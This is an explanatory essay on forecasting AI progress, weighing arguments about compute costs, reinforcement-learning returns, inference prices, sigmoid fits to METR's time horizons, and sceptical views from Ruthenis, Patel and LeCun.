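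Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that training compute was growing roughly fivefold a year and training costs roughly 3.5-fold, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. Ord also cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year. Combined with the fivefold growth in training compute, this multiplies effective compute by 15 each year. The ECI rises 14 points a year. If it depended only on the logarithm of effective compute, each tenfold increase would add about 12 points, and the yearly gain would split as follows.

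| What keeps improving | Growth in effective compute | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, hardware prices and algorithms | 15-fold | 14 |
| Spending and hardware prices only | 5-fold | 8.3 |
| Hardware prices and algorithms, with flat spending | 4.3-fold | 7.5 |
| Algorithms only, with flat compute | 3-fold | 5.7 |

Flat spending would cut the pace almost in half. If the horizon's growth slowed in proportion, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about seven and a half months. The actual slowdown would probably be worse, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. The table's figures for training also include gains that came partly from letting models write longer answers.

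Ord gives little weight to better algorithms because they reduce the compute needed for every level of quality by the same factor, which leaves the curve just as steep. This is a serious objection in computer science but matters much less for a forecast. If the compute needed falls threefold every year, the score rises by the same steady amount as it would if the compute used grew threefold every year.

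### Prediction error is not ability

The main objection to the million-fold figure is that it describes prediction error, and people use language models for other things. Loss is a logarithm, so a model with a loss of L typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of e^(−L). Halving the loss from 6 to 3 raises that probability from about 0.25% to 5%, a factor of 20.

No model can eliminate the loss entirely, since a writer could often have chosen several words equally well. Suppose this irreducible part makes up 1.7 of a loss of 3. Halving the other 1.3 would lower the total to 2.35, which under the 2020 law takes about 130 times the compute, compared with a million times to halve the whole loss. Ord notes that the later Chinchilla scaling law looks even worse than a power law, because its curve flattens. But any curve that approaches a floor flattens, so this doesn't by itself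 mean that useful improvements are getting harder to find.

Ability, measured by time horizon, can grow a lot while the loss barely changes. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, compute grew about 5,000-fold, which cuts the loss by 35% under the 2020 law, while METR's 50% horizon grew almost 90-fold. The horizon therefore doubled with every fourfold increase in compute, or roughly every sevenfold increase in effective compute, which also counts four years of better algorithms. This means the raw compute required grew about as the square of the horizon in hours, and the effective compute about as the cube. Both relationships are superlinear, but neither is close to exponential. The exact powers are unreliable because the estimate rests on two endpoints and GPT-4 also had extra training in following instructions.

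Loss can also fall without ability improving. A model trained on endless nursery rhymes would keep getting better at predicting nursery rhymes without becoming more useful. GPT-4 had already learned from much of the best text that people have written, and Ord points to reports from unnamed employees that much larger models after it brought only modest gains. Loss may have kept falling as the scaling law predicts while the gains in usefulness shrank.

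Ord accepts that the value of AI may grow much faster than its accuracy. He thinks this is why people such as Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were so impressed by the scaling laws. Compute could still grow thousands of times over before it became unaffordable, and a system able to do half of all human work would repay enormous costs. Small gains in reliability can also be worth a lot. According to METR's note, going from 95% to 100% can be far more valuable than going from 40% to 45%.

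### Reinforcement learning

Since 2024, companies have put much of their additional compute into reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought. Ord thinks the returns to reinforcement learning are even worse than those to ordinary training. He bases his estimate on the two halves of OpenAI's o1 chart, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains. Using 100 times as much inference compute raises the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raises it only from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times the compute. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

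To compare this with ordinary training on text, Ord uses two outside estimates that increasing inference compute 1,000 times improves a model about as much as increasing training compute 100 times. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, times as much reinforcement learning compute. The likely cause is a shortage of feedback. In ordinary training the model can learn from every word it predicts, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words and then get feedback only on whether the answer was right.

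Such poor returns were still worthwhile at first, because companies began with very little reinforcement learning. In the next table, the compute for text training is set at 1, and the compute for reinforcement learning grows tenfold with each row. If Ord is right, each tenfold increase brings the same benefit.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
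| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

In October 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were probably not far from the third row. He thought reinforcement learning compute could grow about tenfold before it matched the compute used for text training, and tenfold again after that, since OpenAI had shown with GPT-4.5 that it could afford ten times GPT-4's compute. He therefore expected at most a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The ECI's steady rise through 2026 fits this forecast, but it also fits forecasts of no slowing.

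Epoch AI doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its chart, and Ord had to read the slopes off a handful of points. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one study of reinforcement learning, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one on comparable benchmarks, though the study used much less compute than o1 or o3 did. OpenAI also had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of its costs.

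The estimate is very sensitive to this slope. If reinforcement learning gave twice the gain for each tenfold increase in compute, the 10,000 would drop to 100. But the table doesn't depend on the slope, because once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, another tenfold increase raises the total cost almost tenfold, however much the model improves. The prediction that scaling will stop being cheap therefore looks safer than a prediction of how much progress will then slow.

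### Longer tasks and heavier spending

Ord thinks most of the gains from reinforcement learning come from teaching models to use longer chains of thought well. This shifts costs from training, which a company pays for once, to inference, which it pays for every time someone gives the model a task. The cost per task has risen a great deal.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that this cost can rise for two reasons. A model may cost more to run on a task of the same size, or it may be used for a bigger task. Human costs also rise with the size of the task. An engineer who charges $120 an hour costs eight times as much for an eight-hour job as for a one-hour job, but this is not a case of diminishing returns. Greenblatt therefore measures the cost of AI as a share of what a person would charge for the same work. The prices for the models below are invented.

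| | Task length | AI cost | Human cost | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 hour | $6 | $120 | 5% |
| Model B | 8 hours | $48 | $960 | 5% |
| Model C | 8 hours | $480 | $960 | 50% |
| Successor to B | 64 hours | $384 | $7,680 | 5% |
| Successor to C | 64 hours | $38,400 | $7,680 | 500% |

Going from A to B multiplies the total cost by 8, but the cost per hour of work stays the same, so developers can repeat the step. Going from A to C multiplies the total cost by 80, with a factor of 8 from the longer task and a factor of 10 from higher spending on each hour of work. Only the factor of 10 supports Ord's worry, because repeating that increase would make the model cost five times as much as a person.

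Greenblatt suspects that progress in 2025 mostly resembled the step from A to B. This is a judgment, not a measurement, because he made up the data in his charts to illustrate the idea. A 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues, which METR's note quotes, offers some support. They compared how several generations of models respond to larger budgets and found that newer models improved mainly by being more reliable and doing tasks that older ones could not, and less by being more efficient.

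Failed attempts add to the cost. If a model succeeds half the time and someone can cheaply check its work, each success costs two attempts on average. For tasks beyond a model's horizon this can get expensive quickly. *Agent economics* builds on an earlier finding of Ord's that success rates fall like radioactive decay, so that a model with a 50% chance on a one-hour task has a 25% chance on a two-hour task and 6% on a four-hour one. The cost per success at length t is then

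cost = c × t × 2^(t/h)

where c is the price per hour of work and h is the 50% horizon. For Model B, with c at $6 and h at 8 hours, a success on a 32-hour task costs about $3,100, still less than the engineer's $3,840. On a 64-hour task it costs about $98,000, against $7,680 for the engineer.

That result depends on how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. On METR's logistic curve, it falls much more slowly for long tasks. With β at 0.7, Model B would succeed on 11% of 64-hour tasks instead of 0.4%, and each success would cost about $3,500, less than half the human price. METR has too few long tasks to show which curve is right for the strongest models. People can also avoid much of the problem by splitting a long project into parts and checking each one.

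### What running the models costs

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) estimates the price of AI work per human hour, which is another way to express Greenblatt's share. It uses a METR chart that plots several models' time horizons against spending per task. At their cheapest points, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost far more near the limit of what they could do. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour, and o3's reached $350 on tasks of an hour and a half.

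GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the cost of one task rose from about $10 to $240, a factor of 25. The longer task time accounts for a factor of 2.7 and the higher hourly cost for a factor of 9. For a single model working near its limit, most of the extra cost comes from the rise in hourly cost that worries Ord.

This does not establish that each new generation costs more per hour than the last. Ord found only a weak correlation on that question, among a small number of models. He also warned that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates and that the true prices might be several times lower.

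*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), from MIT's FutureTech group, gives a much larger set of prices for benchmark runs, from April 2024 to November 2025. It calculates each price by multiplying the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) used in the run by the lowest token price available at the time. The benchmarks are AIME-style math problems, the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and the software problems of SWE-bench Verified. For the models that offered the best score for their price, the paper estimates how fast the price of a given score fell. It also compares the yearly improvement in scores with and without an adjustment for the rising cost of the runs.

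| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a given score (90% interval) | Share of yearly progress left at constant cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 52% |
| AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) | 81% |

On GPQA-Diamond, about half the progress came with higher spending, which is good evidence for Ord's view. On the other two benchmarks, most of the progress would have remained if cost had been held constant. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning particularly helped with mathematics and software, without directly raising the cost of inference. The SWE-bench estimate uses only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that prices did not fall. The GPQA result also depends on the choice of models. Adjusting for cost made no difference to the rate of progress among the seven models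 that set a record score.

Running the record-setting models became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. The questions on these benchmarks stay the same, so the increase does not come from longer tasks. The cost of a record can rise even while the price of inference falls. If the price drops tenfold but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The increase started from a low base, however. Among models that were ever on the frontier of price and performance, the median cost of a full GPQA-Diamond run was 8 cents.

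METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) compares people and AI at the same budget on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers already compete to train as fast as possible. METR estimates that a further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then let six AI models start from a highly optimised version and spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that the budget at which people became the better choice ranged from $0 to $3,300. Even the best agent therefore hit diminishing returns at a budget that pays for about 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed $150 an hour. The result covers only one task, which was unusually hard because people had already found most of the easy improvements.

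### The pace of affordable progress

Epoch AI's main reply to Ord is that high inference costs don't last. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. A job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost between $5,000 and $10,000 a year later, and between $500 and $2,000 after two years. For example, in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2 cost more per token, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is still a rate of about fivefold a year.

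New abilities would then reach ordinary users after a delay. Ord expects the delay to grow, because each new ability starts out more expensive relative to human labour than the last. In one example, this starting price, as a share of the human price, triples every year, and the cost of each ability then falls sevenfold a year. An ability that arrives a year later therefore takes an extra log(3)/log(7), or 0.56, years to become affordable. People with a fixed budget would take 1.56 years to get the progress that the best models make in one year. For them, a four-month doubling time for the horizon becomes a little over six months, or ten months if the starting price rises 18-fold a year, the top of MIT's range.

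In both cases the affordable horizon still grows exponentially, but more slowly. Under Ord's cost argument, the horizon could grow linearly only if prices stopped falling or the starting price rose ever faster. Prices might well fall more slowly. Epoch AI notes that developers often achieve low prices by training small models to imitate large ones, but that these models tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. It also notes that below some size a model may be too small for general work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns that a chip shortage could also raise the price of the best models for a time, even while cheaper models catch up.

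The best-supported part of Ord's view is that the pace of progress depends on growth in compute. Equal gains on the ECI have accompanied equal multiples of compute, and no measurement so far suggests that the same gains would have come at constant spending. This is compatible with METR's exponential trend while spending grows. If spending levels off, however, a simple extension of METR's trend would still predict a doubling of the horizon every four months, whereas Ord's argument implies that ECI growth would slow from 14 points a year to 7.5 or fewer.

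## The view that progress is already levelling off

Ord expects progress to slow when companies can no longer multiply their compute. Others think the slowdown has already begun, or will begin soon however much companies spend, because the methods behind today's models are nearing their limits. Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania made a detailed quantitative case for this view in February 2026. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that its steepest point had passed eight months earlier.

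New models exceeded the top of that curve within weeks. The researchers' broader point, that a series of S-curves can look like an exponential until new curves stop appearing, has held up much better.

### The sigmoid fitted to METR's horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, use the 15 models that METR counts as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fit the curve

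h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI, h is a model's 50% horizon, d is its release date and γ is the ceiling. A computer adjusts γ, δ₁ and δ₂ until the average squared difference between the curve and METR's horizons is as small as possible. The inflection point, where δ₁d + δ₂ is zero, comes out at 6 June 2025. After that date the horizon keeps rising, but by less each month.

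Kwa and colleagues at METR had also tried a sigmoid. They wrote in an appendix that its inflection point lay far in the future, and took this as a reason to set it aside. Ge and colleagues object, fairly, that METR gave no numbers to support that claim.

The two teams had nearly the same data but measured errors differently. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 50% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fit their sigmoid to the raw horizon in minutes. For GPT-2, which had a horizon of 2.4 seconds, a 50% miss is 0.02 minutes, or 0.0004 when squared. For GPT-5, which had a horizon of 137 minutes on METR's first set of tasks, it is 68.5 minutes, or about 4,700 when squared. The GPT-5 miss counts roughly 12 million times as much, so the last few models almost entirely determine the shape of the curve.

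Over those last few models, progress looked fairly linear when plotted in minutes. A sigmoid is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the best-fitting one has its inflection point there.

### The ceiling

Ge and colleagues do not give the ceiling γ, but it is twice the curve's value at the inflection point, which the data determine fairly closely. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes in August. A straight line between them passes through 112 minutes on 6 June, the date of the inflection point, which puts the ceiling at about 225 minutes, or 3.7 hours.

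The reported error also limits how high the curve's ceiling can be. The mean squared error is 27.37 over 15 models, so the squared errors add up to 411, and the curve cannot miss any single model by more than the square root of that, about 20 minutes. The curve therefore reaches at most 157 minutes at GPT-5's release and less than that two months earlier, so its ceiling must be below twice 157 minutes, or 5.2 hours.

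METR tested later models on a newer set of tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer. A fair comparison should therefore raise the ceiling by the same proportion, from 3.7 to about 5.8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, twice the adjusted ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April with at least 16 hours, almost three times the ceiling. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, so its true horizon might be below the ceiling if the estimate is far too high, but overestimates are much less likely to explain both models' results.

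The curve also fits earlier models poorly. A sigmoid with this ceiling and inflection date that passes close to o1 and GPT-5 gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than 30 seconds, whereas METR measured about four minutes. It gives GPT-2 a horizon of roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. These misses barely affect an error measured in minutes, but they are very large on a logarithmic scale.

The sigmoid has an error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but METR chose its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm, so it was bound to do worse on errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also say that continued exponential growth is plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. Yet *Position*, the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, still states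 that the inflection point has passed, and its title flatly denies exponential growth.

### Two S-curves that multiply

The paper's second model is more interesting, because it offers a reason why progress might stall. It splits a model's ability into what it can do without a trained chain of thought and what reasoning adds:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

base = σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

reasoning = σ(θ₁d + θ₂) for reasoning models, and 0 for all others

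Both parts follow an S-curve over release dates. Because the two are multiplied, reasoning adds more to a strong base model than to a weak one. Ge and colleagues choose the parameters that make the successes and failures on METR's individual tasks most likely. The fitted base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The reasoning curve's inflection point is on 6 June 2026, exactly a year after the single sigmoid's.

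On this view, larger models and more data drove progress until further scaling became too expensive. Training models to reason then became the main source of progress, because the technique was new and still had easy gains left. Those gains will level off too, and progress will stop unless someone finds another method of similar importance.

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version, a product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points:

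f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

Before time 0 the product grows like e^(kx). After the last inflection point, at kα, it stays between 1/4 and its maximum of 1. In between it behaves roughly like

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

The proportional growth rate of this expression is k − x/α. With five components, the rate starts at 5 and falls by 1 each time another component passes its inflection point. So the theorem describes growth that slows throughout the middle period, while METR's doubling times became shorter after 2023. The model that Ge and colleagues fit can produce such a speed-up because reasoning contributes nothing before late 2024, but the simplified version in the theorem has no component that starts late.

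The theorem shows that any product of a fixed number of S-curves must flatten, since each of them does, but it doesn't show when AI progress will bend. The authors largely acknowledge that they are assuming the parts are logistic, that they multiply, and that no third one will arrive. The dates come from the fit, and the evidence for the second date is thin. At most seven of the 15 models are reasoning models, and all of them came out before the supposed inflection point, in the early phase when a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential.

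The paper's comparison of curve shapes isn't strong evidence of levelling off either. The mean squared error is 204 with sigmoids for the two parts, 2,875 with exponentials, and 512 with flexible splines (smooth curves joined from polynomial pieces). But when γ₂ is close to zero, the version with exponentials becomes METR's plain exponential, which has an error of only 340, so the best fit with exponentials can't be worse than that. The reported error is higher because the procedure fitted the curves to task outcomes, while the table gives their error on horizons.

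Opus 4.6 also exceeded this model's forecast, though by a smaller margin. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. At METR's long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's 137 minutes would have grown to about four hours by February 2026, or a little over six hours on the new tasks, which is half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. Only horizons for models from the second half of 2026 onwards can test the predicted plateau. The ECI kept rising steadily through 2026, which is mild evidence against an early flattening.

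### Why the data do not date the next bend

An invented example shows how well a series of S-curves can imitate an exponential. Suppose a new training method arrives every two years, and each one eventually multiplies the time horizon by 8. If a method is halfway through its effect at time c, its contribution at time t is

1 + 7 × σ(4(t − c))

with both times in years. Three methods have their midpoints in years 1, 3 and 5. In the right-hand column a fourth follows in year 7. The horizon without any of them is one minute.

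| Year | Three methods | Four methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 36 | 36 |
| 4 | 71 | 71 |
| 5 | 288 | 289 |
| 6 | 504 | 567 |
| 7 | 512 | 2,300 |
| 8 | 512 | 4,030 |

Through year 5 both columns stay close to an exponential with a doubling time of eight months, and a forecaster would see no difference between them. Even in year 6 the gap is only about 12%, well within the error of METR's measurements. By year 8 it is almost eightfold. Fitting a curve to the first five years can't show which column progress will follow, because that depends on whether someone finds the fourth method.

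The airspeed record is a real case of progress levelling off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes three or four generations of engines, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

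Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, but he says we can't infer from this when one will end. Forecasters have often declared the end too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. Successive editions of the World Energy Outlook predicted that the growth of solar power would flatten, but it continued. His third example is the paper from Wharton, the business school where Ge works. The essay reproduces a chart in which an X user, Tenobrus, added the next model released after the analysis. According to Alexander, the curve is the Wharton team's original, not a refit by its critics, so the chart tests what the team proposed. The chart adds only one model, but the comparison with the ceiling leads to the same conclusion.

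For anyone who has no model of what drives the trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted a years has a chance of

a / (a + t)

of lasting at least t more. If the current era of scaling began in 2019, it was seven years old when he wrote. The chance that it would survive two more years was 7/9, which leaves 22% for an earlier end, and the median forecast was another seven years.

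The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander says to count from when the trend last changed shape, which Epoch AI dates to 2024. By Lindy's law, the trend was then two years old and had a 50% chance of changing again within two years. That change could also be another acceleration. Lindy's law is a reasonable answer to someone who insists that progress is levelling off right now, but it doesn't justify much confidence that the present pace will last until 2030. Evidence about what drives the trend, such as how long companies can keep adding compute, should count for more, as Alexander agrees.

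### Slowing gains on percentage scores

Some claims of a slowdown come from ordinary benchmarks. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* (2026) examines four charts that Ethan Mollick, a management professor at Wharton, offered as evidence of exponential progress. One shows scores on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which experts compare a model's work on professional tasks with a human's. Mollick's exponential curve for these scores doubles every 237 days and would have passed 100% in April 2026. The post argues that the scores follow a logistic curve instead, and notes that the 12-point gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was smaller than any earlier gain on the chart.

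The post is right that these charts are poor evidence for an exponential, but they are equally poor evidence that ability is levelling off, because gains in percentage points shrink near the top of any test. The 12-point rise from GPT-5.2's 71% to GPT-5.4's 83% doubles the odds of success, as would a 17-point rise from 50% to 67%.

### Ruthenis's bear case

Other sceptics point to what language models seem unable to learn. In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis argued that no known way of improving language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work people can. He expected scaling laws to hold, but he thought lower prediction error would bring less and less general intelligence, since a model can also reduce its error by memorising more facts and solution patterns. In his view, models are good at problems close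 to those in their training data but go wrong on long tasks that take them far from any pattern they know.

Ruthenis thinks someone will probably find a different approach to AI in the 2030s, and that the resulting AI will by default kill everyone within a year.

Some of his predictions can now be checked, with mixed results. He thought GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. This is hard to judge because he meant successive increases in the scale of training, and he expected OpenAI to use the name GPT-5 for a combination of existing systems instead. He also dismissed "meaningless benchmark jumps" in advance, so GPT-5's longer time horizon would not count against his prediction. His forecast extends to a GPT-6 trained with 10,000 times the compute, perhaps by 2029. OpenAI already used the name GPT-6 in 2026, so the names no longer indicate what he meant.

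He was, if anything, too optimistic about near-term progress in mathematics. He mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, though he allowed that it might take years. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026, about nine months later than he mostly expected. He also expected that longer chains of thought would not lead to AI "solving" mathematics, and warned that if they did, the rest of his predictions might fail. Saturating a benchmark falls well short of solving mathematics, but it is a step towards the outcome he said might undermine his other predictions.

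Ruthenis's claim about reinforcement learning has held up best. He predicted that its benefits would not spread far beyond fields where a computer can easily check the answer, which is consistent with the gap METR still finds between coding and tasks that call for judgment. But that gap is a difference in degree. His stronger claim, that models were still as bad at staying on course as GPT-3.5, does not fit the thousandfold rise in METR's time horizon since that model. Ruthenis replies that METR's tasks are much tidier than real projects, which is true, but tidiness alone can't explain such a rise on the same kind of task.

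He also expected the alternatives to his view to lose their remaining plausibility by the end of 2025, but opinion moved the other way. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes scepticism in 2025, after which many experts suddenly began in early 2026 to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. This change of opinion does not prove him wrong, but the evidence had not settled the matter in his favour by the date he set.

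### Patel on skills trained in one at a time

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a different reason for doubt. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes how companies buy practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, and pay doctors and other experts to write out examples of their reasoning. Patel argues that most of this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

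Patel gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a standard image-classification problem and easy to train for. Patel answers that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and that every job contains hundreds of such small tasks, which change from day to day. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

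If skills don't transfer, the amount of work that AI can do grows roughly in proportion to the number of skills companies pay to train. At a constant rate of spending, that growth would be linear, with no sudden plateau. Scores could still rise quickly on tests that resemble the training, which would explain why models keep impressing people while replacing few jobs.

The argument's weak step is inferring companies' long-term expectations from what they buy. A company that expects models to learn much better in three years would still pay for Excel training now, because it wants to sell a product that can use Excel this year. Training on many different environments may also teach models some general skill at handling new ones. Patel considers another reply, that companies only need to train an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how to make models learn. He finds it implausible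 that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on without success for most of a century.

Patel expects progress to continue rather than stall. He predicts that by 2030 AI will make substantial progress on learning from experience and bring in hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. He does not expect it to automate all knowledge work by then, and he thinks AGI will take a decade or two. The dates for these predictions have not yet arrived.

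### LeCun and the next paradigm

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the use of large neural networks with many layers), thinks that language models are the wrong route to AGI, though the first AGI may still use deep learning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also by Alexander, summarises both positions. Neither claim, as Alexander summarises it, includes a date or a score, so METR's chart can't refute it. A model might reach a horizon of several months on software tasks and still lack something that AGI requires.

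Alexander argues that even if LeCun is right, the delay could be short. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was nine years old when he wrote, so Lindy's law gives a median of nine years until an equally important invention and a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as large as deep learning itself, which he dates to 2010, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance within about five. He adds that companies would turn to the alternatives within months if the current method stopped working, and that they already have the computers to scale up a new one quickly.

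The stacked S-curves of Ge and colleagues need less than this to stay exponential, only another advance about as important as reasoning. Alexander's list of landmarks dates reasoning to 2024, so Lindy's law would put the chance of another such advance within two years at one half. This estimate is crude, because people choose such landmarks in hindsight and a list of successes leaves out fields that ran out of ideas. The airspeed record, from Alexander's earlier essay, shows that the next generation of a technology sometimes never comes.

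## The argument that functions of higher degree cost disproportionately more to learn

Past scores can't show when progress will slow, so anyone who expects it to slow needs a reason why the next improvement should be harder than the last. One possible reason is that easy tasks depend on a few facts taken one at a time, while hard tasks depend on combinations of many facts. If the compute needed to learn a combination rises steeply with its size, the same amount of added compute will bring smaller and smaller improvements.

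This argument has no well-known published statement. The following is a reconstruction:

1. Harder abilities are functions of higher degree, meaning that more things interact in them at once.
2. The cost of learning a function rises faster than its degree.
3. Equal amounts of resources therefore buy smaller and smaller increases in degree.
4. So progress in AI will become linear or stop.

The last line follows from the others only if one also assumes that resources will not grow fast enough to keep up with the rising amount needed, and that a smaller increase in degree means a smaller increase in ability. Without those assumptions, progress could still be exponential even if the resources needed to learn a function rise very steeply with its degree.

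### What degree measures

Suppose a pharmacist wants to predict how unwell a patient's medicines will make them, as a number of points. Let a be 1 if the patient takes medicine A and 0 if not, and define b and c in the same way for medicines B and C. If each medicine has its own effect whatever else the patient takes, the formula might be

points = 2a + b

This function has degree 1. If A and B also react with each other, the formula needs a term that multiplies them:

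points = 2a + b + 5ab

The product ab is zero unless the patient takes both medicines. A patient who takes both scores 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 points instead of 3. The function now has degree 2, because its terms multiply at most two inputs together. A reaction that occurs only when a patient takes all three medicines would add a term such as 20abc and raise the degree to 3.

Degree is different from size. A formula that adds up the separate effects of a thousand medicines is very long but still has degree 1.

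Degree also depends on what counts as an input. The area of a rectangle is length times width, which has degree 2, but the logarithm of the area is the sum of the logarithms of length and width, which has degree 1 if those logarithms are the inputs. If the pharmacist's records have a column for "takes A and B together", the pair is a single input. Neural networks build such combined inputs in their inner layers, which is why they need depth, as the machine-learning blogger Beren notes. A task that has a high degree in terms of raw text may therefore have a low degree in terms of the features a trained model has already learned.

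### Counting the possible combinations

If the pharmacy stocks 100 medicines, the number of possible terms that combine k of them is

100 × 99 × … × (100 − k + 1) / (1 × 2 × … × k)

For pairs this is 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950. The last column of the table assumes that each patient has a 10% chance of taking each medicine, independently of the others.

| Medicines combined | Possible terms | Increase over the row above | Patients who take a given combination |
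|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 49.5-fold | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 32.7-fold | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 24.3-fold | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 19.2-fold | 1 in 100,000 |

Larger combinations are both more numerous and rarer, so a learner has more candidates to consider and less evidence about each.

More possible terms do not necessarily make learning proportionally harder, though. A patient on ten medicines provides evidence about 45 pairs, 120 triples and 210 quadruples at once. In principle, 22 yes-or-no answers can identify one quadruple among 3.9 million, if each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates. A triple takes 18. Quadruples therefore require only slightly more information than triples, but a learner that has to check the candidates one by one does 24 times as much work. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and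 Misiakiewicz, 2023) draws the same distinction between the data and the computation that a problem requires.

A network needs much more computation to find out which inputs belong together than to combine them once it knows. Multiplying 64 inputs takes only 63 multiplications, which can be done in six rounds of pairing. Beren points out that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates pieces of text to one another, already covers every pair.

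For a learner without any clues about the function, the resources needed to learn it grow roughly as n^D, where n is the number of inputs and D is the degree. Abbe and colleagues cite proofs that kernel methods, an older family of algorithms that compare examples by a fixed measure of similarity, cannot do better. Neural networks sometimes can, if smaller combinations of inputs give a hint of the larger one. There is no such hint when the task is to learn parity, which is whether the number of ones in a hidden set of bits is odd or even. *The subset parity learning problem* explains why gradient-based training cannot solve this task in polynomial time.

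### From a cost to a growth curve

The resources needed to learn a function can grow "faster than the degree" at very different rates. Raising the degree D from 4 to 8 multiplies them by 4 if they grow as D², but by 100 million if they grow as 100^D.

Take Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year. If a function of degree D costs D² units of compute, then after t years, leaving out constants,

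D² = 5^t

D = 5^(t/2) = 2.24^t

The degree grows exponentially and doubles about every ten months. If the cost is 100^D instead,

100^D = 5^t

D × log₁₀(100) = t × log₁₀(5)

D = 0.699t / 2 = 0.35t

The degree now grows linearly, by one every 2.9 years.

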